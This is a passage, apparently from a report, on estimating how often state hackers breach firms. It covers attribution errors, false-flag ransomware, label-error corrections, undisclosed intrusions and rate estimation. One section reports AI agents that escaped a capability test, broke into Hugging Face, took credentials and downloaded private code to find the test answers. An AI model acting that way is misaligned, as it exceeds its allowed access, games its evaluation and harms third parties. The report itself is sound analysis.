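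Malware is also easy to imitate. In 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had made part of the code look North Korean, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. An analyst misled by the code would have blamed the wrong country but still correctly counted the attack as a state one. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* allows for such tricks by giving some kinds of evidence more weight than others and basing its confidence level on the resulting score.

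Working hours can help separate teams. *Surfacing A Hydra* (Demboski, 2024) describes an operation that overlapped with the activity of six known groups or clusters. One part of the operation often took place between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Chinese time. This is weak evidence of state involvement, because Chinese criminals live in the same time zone.

Investigators usually state their confidence in words. For example, the security company ESET had "medium confidence" that the Russian group Sandworm carried out a destructive attack on a Polish energy company in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Oil shipments, drone makers, and a poisoned code library* (2026). Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some government statements mentioned evidence, and only a few gave a level of confidence.

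An analyst can turn confidence ratings such as "high" and "medium" into probabilities, but has to choose the numbers. If "high" means a 90% chance that a state was responsible and "medium" means 65%, 20 cases of each give 31 expected state intrusions, compared with 40 if every case is counted as a state intrusion.

### When state hackers work for themselves

APT41 is a Chinese group whose members faced American charges in 2020. Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* concludes with high confidence that the group spies for the state and separately steals from video game companies for its own profit. The group has stolen source code and manipulated virtual currencies. It once tried to steal data from a healthcare organisation while also trying to deploy ransomware at a game studio.

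APT41 was most active against game companies between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. Chinese time, and against other targets between 2 p.m. and 10 p.m. This suggests that the hackers do their private work after their day jobs. But the two periods overlap for four hours, so the time of an intrusion may not show whether it was espionage or private crime. The tools may not show this either, because APT41 commits its private crimes with malware that Chinese groups normally reserve for espionage.

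An analyst should therefore classify each intrusion, not just the group. If 40% of the roughly 17 victims a year in the APT41 charges were hacked for private profit, the state's share would be about 10 a year. Classifying each intrusion is especially important for thefts of source code, which Mandiant lists among the group's crimes for profit. Mandiant had seen no evidence of the group stealing intellectual property for the state since late 2015.

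APT41's private crimes still helped the state. By breaking into game companies' production systems, the group developed methods that it later used to tamper with other companies' software updates. The simplest rule is to classify an intrusion by its purpose at the time and record any later use by the state separately.

Some contractors steal data first and look for a buyer later, as i-Soon sometimes did. It makes sense to count these thefts as state intrusions if an agency bought the data, and to list thefts of unsold data separately.

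### Spies who pose as criminals

In 2022, attacks on the Presidency of Brazil and on AIIMS, a major Indian healthcare institution, were publicly reported as ransomware incidents. Milenkoski and Vögele's *ChamelGang & Friends* later linked both to ChamelGang, a suspected Chinese espionage group. Any database that recorded them as ordinary ransomware would have misclassified two state intrusions.

A more elaborate disguise came to light in 2026. The security company Rapid7 investigated an intrusion that looked like the work of Chaos, a criminal ransomware operation. The attackers emailed the victim, opened ransom negotiations and published stolen data on Chaos's website. But they never encrypted any files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran-Linked APT Posed as Chaos Ransomware Member in Espionage Campaign* (2026). Rapid7 also found a code-signing certificate and an internet domain linked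 to earlier operations by MuddyWater, a group affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry.

Chaos had claimed 36 victims by late March 2026, according to The Hacker News' *MuddyWater Uses Microsoft Teams to Steal Credentials in False Flag Ransomware Attack* (2026). Most of those cases probably never had an investigation like Rapid7's, so other state operations could be among them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage* (2026) reports a warning from the security firm NCC Group that Chinese, Russian and North Korean state operations have also used ransomware as a front. However, Milenkoski says in Dark Reading's *'ChamelGang' APT Disguises Espionage Activities With Ransomware* that espionage groups use ransomware mainly for disruption or money. If he is right, finding a state group behind a ransomware attack doesn't prove that the group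 was after the victim's secrets.

Even a small share of ransomware attacks being disguised state operations could noticeably raise the count of state breaches. About 10,600 of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data involved ransomware. If 1% of those were state operations, they would add about 4% to Verizon's count of state-affiliated breaches. At 5%, they would add about 22%.

Some cases may not fit either category. Recorded Future (2025) analysed leaked communications that show intermediaries for Russian intelligence coordinating specific tasks with criminal leaders. A theft by one of those gangs could be a state operation, an ordinary crime or both, depending on who asked for it.

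### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes stolen credentials and access to internal datasets. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which AI model the attacker had used. It reported the intrusion to the police.

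Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities, and they escaped the test environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face's systems. No government or criminal had ordered the attack.

The two companies linked the break-in to the agents by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might have found the link alone, but OpenAI's files made it much easier.

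The attacker was many software agents trying to pass a test, but before 20 July an analyst could reasonably have suspected a state, because the victim was an important AI company and the attacker was persistent and technically skilled. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, so an analyst could easily have counted the case as a state theft of source code. The usual clues about motive and working hours are of little use for identifying this kind of attacker. A database with only "state" and "criminal" categories would have forced a wrong classification, so it needs at least "other" and "unknown" as well.

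### How reliable are the labels?

*A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the data that two leading security vendors sold about hackers. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups. The study looked at indicators, which are technical traces such as the addresses of attackers' servers or the digital fingerprints of malware files. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for these groups appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap for any group was 21%.

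This means that customers could seldom check one vendor's label against the other's. When both vendors did report the same indicator, the second was on average more than a month behind the first. The 96% figure is not a rate of disagreement about who was responsible, since each vendor may have seen a different part of the same group's activity and labelled it correctly.

Even comparing the vendors required matching the names they use for each group. ETDA, a Thai government agency, lists 12 names for APT41 from nine organisations. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025) describes a malware dataset whose builders merged such aliases and had experts trace a sample of labels back to the original reports. Such tracing can catch copying errors, but a correctly copied label is still wrong if the report's attribution was wrong.

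Automated attribution can name the wrong group but the right country, an error that would distort a count of intrusions by group but not a count of state intrusions. The system in *AURA* (2025) attributed a report about Russia's APT28 to APT29, another Russian group, and one about North Korea's Lazarus to Kimsuky, another North Korean group. It ranked the correct group second in both cases.

A program trained only on state groups could cause worse errors. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) points out that many methods can choose only among the groups in their training data. If all of those groups work for states, the program will attribute even a criminal's malware to a state.

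### Correcting for wrong labels

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. They correct the estimate using the test's sensitivity and specificity. For hacking, sensitivity is the share of state intrusions that investigators label "state", and specificity is the share of other intrusions that they label "not state".

Call the true share of state intrusions p. The "state" labels include the real state cases that investigators recognised, plus the other cases that they mislabelled:

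observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose investigators label 10% of incidents as state intrusions, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. The true share is then (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or about 12%. Of 1,000 incidents, about 123 are state intrusions, and investigators recognise 74 of them. They also mislabel 26 of the other 877, so they label 100 incidents as state intrusions in total.

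The table keeps the observed share at 10% and sensitivity at 60%.

| Specificity | True share | "State" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 8% |
| 97% | 12% | 26% |
| 95% | 9% | 45% |
| 93% | 6% | 66% |
| 90% | 0% | 100% |

If specificity falls from 97% to 90%, the estimated share of state intrusions drops to zero, because investigators would mislabel 10% of criminal cases and those errors would account for all the "state" labels. Below 90%, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. Sensitivity matters less. With specificity at 97%, even perfect sensitivity would leave the estimated share at 7%.

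When state intrusions are rare, even a small error rate on other incidents can make most "state" labels wrong. Suppose investigators correctly label 60% of state intrusions (sensitivity) and 97% of other incidents (specificity). If 200 of 10,000 incidents are state intrusions, they label 120 of those correctly but also mislabel 294 of the other 9,800, so 71% of the "state" labels are wrong. If 5,000 of the incidents were state intrusions, only 5% of the "state" labels would be wrong. A "state" label from the same investigators is therefore more likely to be correct in data about foreign ministries, which states attack often, than in data about all companies. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the share of positive results that are correct.

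The disguised cases suggest that sensitivity is well below 100%. Specificity is much harder to estimate, because measuring it requires a set of cases whose culprits are known for certain. If investigators had mislabelled one of 30 proven criminal cases as a state's, estimated specificity would be about 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 99.9%. With the other figures unchanged, the true share could then be anywhere from zero to about 17%.

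That calculation treats sensitivity as exactly known. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several standard methods assume both error rates are known. It also notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in these rates but performs poorly. A simple alternative is to repeat the calculation for every plausible pair of error rates and report the range of results.

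### Incidents with no named attacker

Many incidents are not attributed to a specific group. The two vendors in the study by Bouwman and colleagues named one in only 35% of their reports. Milenkoski and Vögele describe attacks on 37 organisations that resembled earlier intrusions linked to suspected Chinese and North Korean groups, but they couldn't determine who was responsible, so anywhere from none to all 37 could be state intrusions.

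Leaving out the unlabelled incidents is sound only if they have the same mix of attackers as the labelled ones. That is unlikely, since ransomware gangs announce themselves while careful spies try not to leave a trace. It is safer to treat the attacker as missing data and calculate the state share twice, counting none of the unlabelled incidents as state intrusions the first time and all of them the second.

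Verizon did not identify the type of outside attacker in about 5,500 of its roughly 22,000 breaches. The table assumes that Verizon labelled 14.5% of the known cases as state-affiliated, the midpoint of its two published figures. The last two rows show the results after correcting those labels and then adding the unidentified cases.

| Assumption about the labelled cases | State share if no missing cases are state | State share if all are |
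|---|---|---|
| Labels are correct | 11% | 36% |
| Sensitivity 60%, specificity 97% | 15% | 40% |
| Sensitivity 60%, specificity 90% | 7% | 32% |

The upper figures are too high because some of the 5,500 breaches involved only insiders. Even so, the missing labels create a gap of about 25 percentage points in every row, while the two corrected rows differ by about 8 points. Investigating a random sample of the unlabelled breaches would narrow the range considerably. If 20 out of 100 sampled breaches were state intrusions, the best estimate in the first row would be about 16%.

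## Correcting for intrusions never detected or never disclosed

Correct labels only help with intrusions that somebody recorded. An analyst can estimate the dark figure with two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance that anyone notices an intrusion. The disclosure probability is the chance that an intrusion somebody has noticed becomes public. Then

public cases = true cases × detection probability × disclosure probability.

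If defenders detect half of all state intrusions and 20% of the detected ones become public, the public learns of 10% of all intrusions. Ten public cases then imply about 100 intrusions in total, so the multiplier is 10. The table shows the total that ten public cases imply under other assumptions.

| | 10% disclosed | 20% disclosed | 50% disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% detected | 400 | 200 | 80 |
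| 50% detected | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| 80% detected | 125 | 63 | 25 |

The highest estimate is 16 times the lowest, whereas finding two more public cases would raise the middle estimate only from 100 to 120. Better evidence on the probabilities of detection and disclosure would therefore usually improve the estimate more than a longer search for cases.

The multiplier also depends on the kind of event. It is close to 1 for large thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, because anyone can see the coins leave, but it could be very large for footholds at the same exchanges. Missing attributions raise the multiplier further. If investigators name a state in only 60% of the public cases, the estimate of 100 becomes 167.

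### How many detected intrusions become public

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of those services. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) used 22 freedom-of-information requests to count the reports regulators received in 2024. There were 103, of which 30 concerned cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. The paper concludes that the regulations may miss around two-thirds of such incidents.

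The counts of 30 and 89 cover different periods and different sets of organisations, so their ratio, 34%, should not be read as a disclosure probability. The periods overlap by only eight months. The NCSC also deals with large organisations and government bodies outside the regulations, and it learns of incidents from other sources as well as mandatory reports. Regulators set different reporting thresholds, such as more than 50 patients at risk of harm or more than 750,000 user-hours of lost service. One breach at a supplier produced five of the Scottish health reports, so the 30 reports describe at most 26 separate incidents. Nobody has matched the two lists, so some of the 30 may not be among the 89.

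The ratio is also unstable. The NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 the following year, although the total number of incidents it handled went from 430 to 429. If NIS reports had stayed at 30, the apparent disclosure probability would have fallen from 34% to 15%.

For espionage, the bigger problem is that essential services have to report an incident only if it disrupts service. A hospital or water company has nothing to report if a spy quietly copies its files. All five cybersecurity reports from the health sector in England concerned ransomware. The reports also go to regulators, so even a perfect match between the lists would not show how often the public finds out.

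Australian data give a better idea of how often firms report breaches when the law doesn't require it. Avanzi and colleagues note that data breach notifications there rose by 712% in the first year of mandatory reporting, to about eight times the voluntary level. If the true number of breaches stayed the same, firms had been voluntarily reporting at most 12% of them. Part of the rise could reflect more breaches or more cautious legal advice. But the 12% is relevant to espionage because a firm that loses a chip design and no personal data often still doesn't have to report it.

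Operation Aurora shows a similar pattern. Of the more than 25 victims, only Google (less than 4%) confirmed the attack and blamed China. The names of at least three others became public anyway, bringing the share of publicly identified victims to about 15%.

National security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret, which also supports a low figure. RAND included a few advanced attack methods in its study because several experts said attackers had used them, even though there was no public evidence. Outsiders can't check these accounts, and only six of the 32 people interviewed were national security officials, though those six would be in a better position than most to know.

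This evidence suggests that roughly 5% to 20% of espionage intrusions that don't expose personal data are disclosed. Newer securities rules may have raised that share for listed companies.

### Where the 3% figure comes from

Ali and Hicks also cite an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public. It comes from *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari, Dallal and Whitman, 2022), which compared two American datasets. One covered more than 30,000 cyber insurance policies and the claims made on them, and the other covered more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents. For companies of each size, Sangari, Dallal and Whitman divided the rate of claims by the rate of public incidents to estimate how many claims were made for every incident that became public.

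The result was around 100 for the smallest companies but close to 1 for the largest. The 3% mostly reflects small companies, because the vast majority of companies have revenues below $1 million. Suppose small companies have 9,000 incidents, of which 1% become public, and large companies have 200, all of which become public. Then 290 of the 9,200 incidents become public, or about 3%, even though the rate for large companies is 100%.

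Ten public cases at large technology firms would imply about 333 actual cases based on the 3% figure, but only about ten based on the result for large companies.

The 3% is clearly wrong for large firms, but the lower figure is not reliable for espionage either. The method treats insurance claims as the complete list of incidents, so it leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, losses below the deductible, and most thefts of designs, which insurers rarely cover. A result close to 1 means that large companies' insured incidents usually become public, but their uninsured losses could still be secret.

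The numbers have other weaknesses. The company database lists far more very small businesses than the US census does, which could exaggerate under-reporting among them. For retailers with revenues above about $10 million, the model produces fewer claims than public incidents, and Sangari and colleagues acknowledge that one of their simplifying assumptions may not hold for those retailers.

They also describe the claim rate as claims per policy-year, but the public incident rate as incidents per company, from data collected over decades. If they did not convert the incident rate to a yearly rate, and the data cover 15 years, every result would be 15 times too low. The corrected result for large companies would be about 15 instead of 1.

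### What firms tell survey researchers

Surveys can pick up intrusions that firms noticed but never announced. In Bitkom's *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Germany's digital industry association, 67% of firms were sure that data theft, industrial espionage or sabotage had affected them, and another 29% suspected it. Of the affected firms, 37% attributed at least one incident to a foreign intelligence service, which works out to about 25% of all firms surveyed (67% × 37%) in a year.

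That is hard to believe as a rate of state break-ins, because the survey includes firms with as few as ten employees, and most firms that small probably have little that a foreign government wants. Other German surveys give much lower figures for related events. ZEW's *Companies Suffered Damage from Cyberattacks and Are Sceptical About NIS-2* (2026) reports that about one in seven companies in the information economy suffered damage from cyberattacks of any kind over the past year. RFBerlin's *Nine percent of businesses in Germany fell victim to espionage* draws its figure from a 2023 survey of businesses of all sizes and sectors. The definitions differ, since ZEW counted only attacks that did damage and Bitkom's figures include incidents that weren't cyberattacks. Even so, it would be surprising if foreign intelligence services had hit more firms than all damaging cyberattacks combined.

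The trend in Bitkom's figures is also doubtful. Bitkom's *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft* (2026) reports that the share of affected firms blaming a foreign intelligence service rose from 7% in 2023 to 37% in 2026. Spying may well have increased, but Bitkom reported in 2025 that markedly more firms had identified the culprits or their country with help from the authorities. The share blaming competitors fell from 22% to 9% between 2025 and 2026, so some firms may have changed whom they suspect.

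Surveys can misstate how common intrusions are if victims are more or less likely than other firms to respond. RFBerlin notes that studies of industrial espionage often have only a few hundred respondents and response rates below 10%. If 10% of firms are victims, and victims are twice as likely to respond, about 18% of respondents will be victims. The survey can also underestimate the rate if victims' lawyers tell them not to answer. Surveys also miss intrusions that respondents never noticed.

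### How often defenders notice

Dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, is the most widely published evidence on detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days overall but 122 days for espionage in the cases that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025.

The intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, malware that suspected Chinese hackers hid on network devices, lasted much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at 393 days. The victims included technology companies and online software providers. In multiple cases the hackers downloaded code from internal repositories. In several cases they had removed the malware, and investigators found it only in old backups.

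All of these figures describe intrusions that somebody eventually found. If defenders find 60 out of 100 intrusions after a median of 122 days, the published median is 122 days, and it would be the same if the other 40 had never happened. A longer median dwell time can be a sign of better detection, because finding long-hidden intrusions raises the median. Mandiant's overall median rose from 11 to 14 days largely because of the long-hidden intrusions the company handled in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

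To turn dwell time into a detection probability, an analyst also has to know how long hackers stay. Suppose defenders are equally likely to discover the hackers on any given day, and would take 393 days on average if the hackers never left. If the hackers leave after 90 days, the chance that defenders catch them before then is 1 − exp(−90/393), or about 20%. Investigators may find traces later, but Kutscher warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. A hacker who copies the asset and leaves early could therefore be harder to detect than one who stays for a year.

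Security exercises avoid part of this problem because the testers know about every intrusion, including those that defenders miss. In 2023 CISA, America's civilian cybersecurity agency, ran an exercise called SILENTSHIELD, in which its hackers imitated a state actor inside a large federal agency. They reached the agency's most sensitive systems and moved from there into a partner organisation. A software fault sent 8 gigabytes of traffic across the network in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. After reaching their first goals, the hackers tried to attract attention by using a wider range of methods, many of them less sophisticated. According to SecurityWeek, the agency's security team had still noticed nothing when CISA told it about the intrusion after five months.

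This is only one exercise, and even a security team that catches 80% of intrusions will miss one in five. If 20 similar exercises had all gone unnoticed, we could be 95% confident that the detection probability was below 14%. CISA also published this case for its lessons, so it may not be typical, and a large technology firm may well monitor its network better than the agency in the exercise did. The evidence on detection is therefore much weaker than the evidence on disclosure, and a detection probability anywhere from 20% to 80% seems defensible for a careful state actor at a large technology firm.

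### Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of hidden intrusions without guessing how likely an intrusion is to be detected or disclosed. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many in the next catch are marked.

Lists of intrusions can play the role of the two catches. Suppose one list has 40 cases, another has 30, and 12 cases are on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 30 cases, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the first list should also contain 40% of all cases, so the total is 40 / 0.4, or 100. In general,

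estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists.

The two lists contain 58 different cases, so about 42 are on neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. That assumption often fails for hacking, because everybody records the famous cases. Suppose 10 of the 12 shared cases are so famous that any list would include them. Without them, the lists have 30 and 20 cases and share only two, which implies 300 less famous cases. Adding the 10 famous ones back gives 310, about three times the original estimate. The estimate can also be too high if one list covers mainly American firms and the other mainly European ones, because the lists will then share few cases.

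A third list can reveal such a problem. Suppose lists A and B both come from news reports, while list C has 20 cases from police files and shares four with A and three with B.

| Lists compared | Sizes | Shared cases | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 and 30 | 12 | 100 |
| A and C | 40 and 20 | 4 | 200 |
| B and C | 30 and 20 | 3 | 200 |

Both comparisons with C give 200, so A and B probably overlap too much because they draw on the same news stories. With three or more lists, statisticians can also fit models that allow some pairs to overlap more than chance would predict. But if famous cases are more likely to appear on all three lists, every estimate will still be too low.

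Capture-recapture also requires lists that cover the same period, the same kind of firm and the same level of success, and the analyst has to recognise a case that appears on both. Matches can be hard to spot because indictments often leave victims unnamed. If two lists share 12 cases and the analyst misses four of them, an estimate of 100 intrusions rises to 150. The method can't count intrusions that had no chance of appearing on any list. When every list depends on somebody noticing the intrusion, the result is closer to the number of detected cases than to the true total.

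### Can a large multiplier be wrong?

A detection probability of 20% to 80% and a disclosure probability of 5% to 20% give multipliers from about 6 to 100. A sceptic can fairly object that this range supports almost any conclusion. Someone who believes that states steal from every technology firm can call each missing case secret, so no evidence could prove them wrong.

The objection is strong against a large multiplier that is simply assumed, but the true number of cases has limits. It can't be lower than the number of confirmed cases. The cohort of 20 technology firms had one confirmed theft of a prized asset in 100 firm-years, so a multiplier of 100 would imply 100 thefts. That would be an average of one per firm every year, in a cohort that includes even an investor, Prosus. This is possible, but too implausible to accept without better evidence. A multiplier of 6 would imply a rate of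 6% a year, which is much easier to believe.

Even an empty public record puts some limit on the true number of thefts. If each theft has a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, 30 thefts would all stay secret only about 4% of the time.

Later discoveries can also test an estimate of hidden intrusions. Suppose an analyst estimated in early 2021 that there had been 100 state intrusions in 2020, of which ten were public. If 5% of the remaining secret cases become public each year, about 20 more should be known within five years. If only two are, there were fewer hidden cases than the analyst thought, or they become public more slowly. The analyst therefore has to state both the total and the expected rate of disclosure in advance. The test also works better for older years, because counts for recent years are too low until detection and reporting catch up, as *Modeling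 reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) explains.

Attackers' own files, such as those leaked from the hacking contractor i-Soon or, for human spies, the Stasi archive, allow a more direct test. An analyst could check how many of the 78 intrusions on i-Soon's list were public before the leak. If four were, or about 5%, the multiplier from public intrusions to actual ones would be about 20. Few of i-Soon's targets resembled a large technology firm, though, so the multiplier for such a firm could be quite different.

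## Estimating a rate from few and incomplete cases

When the public record contains no thefts, applying a multiplier for hidden intrusions still gives zero, but an analyst can estimate how high the true rate could be. Suppose there are no known thefts in 20 firm-years. If thefts happen independently at a yearly rate r, the chance of none in T firm-years is exp(−rT). Setting exp(−20r) equal to 5% gives r = 3.0 / 20, or 0.15 thefts per firm-year. Any higher rate would have left the record empty less than 5% of the time. In general, the upper 95% bound on the rate after no events in T firm-years is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three.

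This bound assumes that every theft would have become known. If only one in five would have, the 20 firm-years provide as much information as 4 firm-years of complete records. The bound then rises to 3/4 = 0.75 thefts per firm per year, which means a 53% chance of at least one theft in a year. Even one in five is optimistic, since multiplying the earlier ranges for detection and disclosure at large technology firms gives a 1% to 16% chance that a theft becomes known. At 1%, the bound is 15 thefts per firm per year, which is too high to rule out any plausible rate.

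A record with no thefts is weak evidence of a low rate because such a record is likely whether the true rate is low or high. With complete records, 20 firm-years without a theft would happen 82% of the time at a yearly rate of 1%, and 14% of the time at 10%. Someone who at first thought the two rates equally likely should now be 86% confident in the lower one. If only one theft in five becomes known, 20 firm-years without a known theft would happen 96% of the time at the 1% rate and 67% of the time at the 10% rate, and confidence in the lower rate should rise only to 59%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 firm-years without a known theft if records were complete, and 1,500 if one theft in five became known.

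### Adding earlier knowledge to a small count

The formula exp(−rT) comes from the Poisson model, which describes independent events that happen at a constant average rate. For any number of thefts k, the model gives

P(k thefts in T firm-years) = exp(−rT) × (rT)^k / k!

An analyst usually has some idea of the rate before looking at a particular group of firms. A prior expresses that idea as a probability for each possible rate. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a Poisson rate because its two parameters, a and b, work like a record of a thefts in b earlier firm-years. Updating it only requires adding the new data:

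updated average rate = (a + k) / (b + T).

The cohort of 20 large technology firms, chosen by market value, had one known theft of a prized asset in 100 firm-years. The table shows what three analysts with different priors would conclude from this record. The last column shows what their averages would be for a cohort ten times as large, with ten thefts in 1,000 firm-years.

| Prior | Average before | Average after | 95% interval after | Average with ten times the data |
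|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 theft in 100 firm-years | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 theft in 10 firm-years | 10% | 1.8% | 0.2% to 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 thefts in 30 firm-years | 10% | 3.1% | 0.8% to 6.7% | 1.3% |

Two of the analysts start from an average of 10%, but the one whose prior is worth 30 firm-years changes that estimate less in response to the data. The highest estimate is about three times the lowest when there is one theft, but they differ by only about a quarter when there are ten.

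The prior matters even more if most thefts stay secret. If only one in five becomes known, the cohort's 100 firm-years count as 20, and the three averages are 1.7%, 6.7% and 8.0%. An analyst should publish the prior and show the result under at least one alternative. The prior also has to come from evidence outside the cohort. An analyst who expects a high rate because of the Microsoft signing-key theft, and then updates on a cohort that includes it, counts that theft twice.

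### Borrowing from other sectors

One source for a prior is the record of other sectors. A hierarchical model assumes that each sector has its own rate but that all the rates come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the sectors together. Each sector's estimate then moves part of the way towards the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling:

estimated rate = w × the sector's own rate + (1 − w) × the average across sectors, where w = T / (T + b).

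This is the gamma update in another form, with a/b as the average rate across sectors. A large b means that sectors are similar, so each sector's own record gets less weight. The table assumes an average rate of 2% and a b of 100 firm-years. The figure for cryptocurrency exchanges assumes that there are 100 large exchanges.

| Group | Known thefts | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
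|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical sector with an empty record | 0 in 20 firm-years | 0% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Technology cohort | 1 in 100 firm-years | 1.0% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Large cryptocurrency exchanges | 6 in 283 firm-years | 2.1% | 74% | 2.1% |

The sector with no known thefts gets a higher estimated rate than the technology cohort, which had one. This is reasonable because the sector's 20 firm-years are too few to move its estimate far from the average.

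Pooling gives misleading estimates when the groups differ in ways the analyst already knows about. For the ten largest exchanges, with three thefts in 28 firm-years, the same model would lower the estimated rate from 10.6% to 3.9%. That is probably too low, because North Korea prefers large targets.

Differences in visibility, such as the one between stolen coins and stolen designs, cause a similar problem, so an analyst should correct each sector's exposure before pooling. Two or three sectors also provide too little data to estimate b, so the result depends mostly on the value the analyst picks.

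Studies of data breaches show that results can depend heavily on how organizations are grouped. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found no significant difference in the sizes of breaches at businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, separated large web companies from other businesses. Among breaches of more than 10,000 items of personal data, the median was 6 million items at the web companies, 100 times the median of 60,000 at the other businesses. Pooling the two groups would have hidden this difference.

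### Why recent years look too quiet

Because thefts are often discovered late, any list of them undercounts the most recent years. As with breach notices, dividing each year's count by the share of cases normally known after the same delay corrects for this. The table uses invented numbers for a group of firms in which ten thefts a year eventually become public.

| Year of theft | Known at the end of 2026 | Share normally known by then | Corrected count |
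|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| 2022 | 7 | 70% | 10 |
| 2023 | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 2024 | 3 | 30% | 10 |
| 2025 | 1 | 10% | 10 |

Judging by the raw counts, theft has almost stopped, although the rate never changed. The correction is least reliable for 2025, because one more known case would double the corrected count to 20 and one fewer would reduce it to zero. It is safer to reduce the exposure than to scale up the count. If the group has 100 firms, 2025 counts as 10 firm-years, and the gamma update then works even for a year with no known cases.

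The delays are fairly short for ordinary breaches. Avanzi and colleagues found that companies reported at least 80% of breaches to state attorneys general within a year and 90% within 18 months. In an older database that Wheatley and colleagues examined, the median delay between a breach and its entry was 49 days, but a tenth of the entries took more than 570 days. Adjusting for these delays would do little to correct a count of state thefts, because American charges against Chinese hacking groups came a median of 10 years after the first break-in.

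Correcting for late reporting can reverse a trend. Without the correction, the notices that Avanzi and colleagues studied would have shown breaches falling after 2020, when they were rising. Wheatley and colleagues saw large breaches drop to about 80% of their historical average in the last two years of their data, and judged that late reporting probably caused the drop.

A correction based on old delays will be too small if delays are lengthening, as they were in the notices. If the share of breaches known by now has fallen from 75% to 60%, then 60 known breaches imply a total of 100, but the old share would give only 80. Delay corrections also can't account for thefts that will never become public. Those need the separate multiplier for hidden cases, and an analyst has to check that the disclosure probability used in that multiplier doesn't already allow for late discovery.

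### When a few thefts make up most of the loss

The losses from theft are harder to average than the number of thefts. The best statistical work on this concerns breaches of personal data, where researchers can measure size by the number of items lost. Large breaches roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a breach larger than u is also larger than x is

P(size > x) = (u / x)^α.

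The exponent α measures how quickly breaches become rarer as their size increases. If it is 0.7, breaches of more than 10 million items are about a fifth as common as breaches of more than 1 million. If it is 0.35, they are almost half as common. Whenever α is 1 or less, the largest breaches add so much to the total that the mathematical average is infinite. In practice, the average of a sample jumps with each record breach and never stabilizes.

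Maillart and Sornette estimated an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. They noted that with such a low exponent, the total number of stolen items grows faster than time, even if the number of breaches per year is constant. Doubling the period multiplies the expected total by about 2.6, because a longer period gives more chances for an extreme breach. A rising total therefore does not by itself show that hackers have become more active.

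Later studies differ on whether breaches have become larger. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that large breaches were getting larger but not more frequent. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no increase in either size or frequency.

| Study | Data | Distribution of sizes | Trend |
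|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 events, 2000–2008 | Pareto, exponent 0.7 | Frequency rose until July 2006, then levelled off; sizes stable |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2015 | 619 breaches above 50,000 items, 2007–2015 | Pareto with a maximum, exponent falling from 0.57 to 0.37 | Sizes grew; frequency stable |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2,253 breaches of all sizes, 2005–2015 | Log-normal | No growth in sizes or frequency |
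| Wheatley and colleagues, 2019 | 1,713 breaches above 10,000 items, 2005–2017 | For hacks, Pareto with exponent falling from 0.6–0.7 to 0.3–0.4 | Hacks grew in size and frequency; other types stable |

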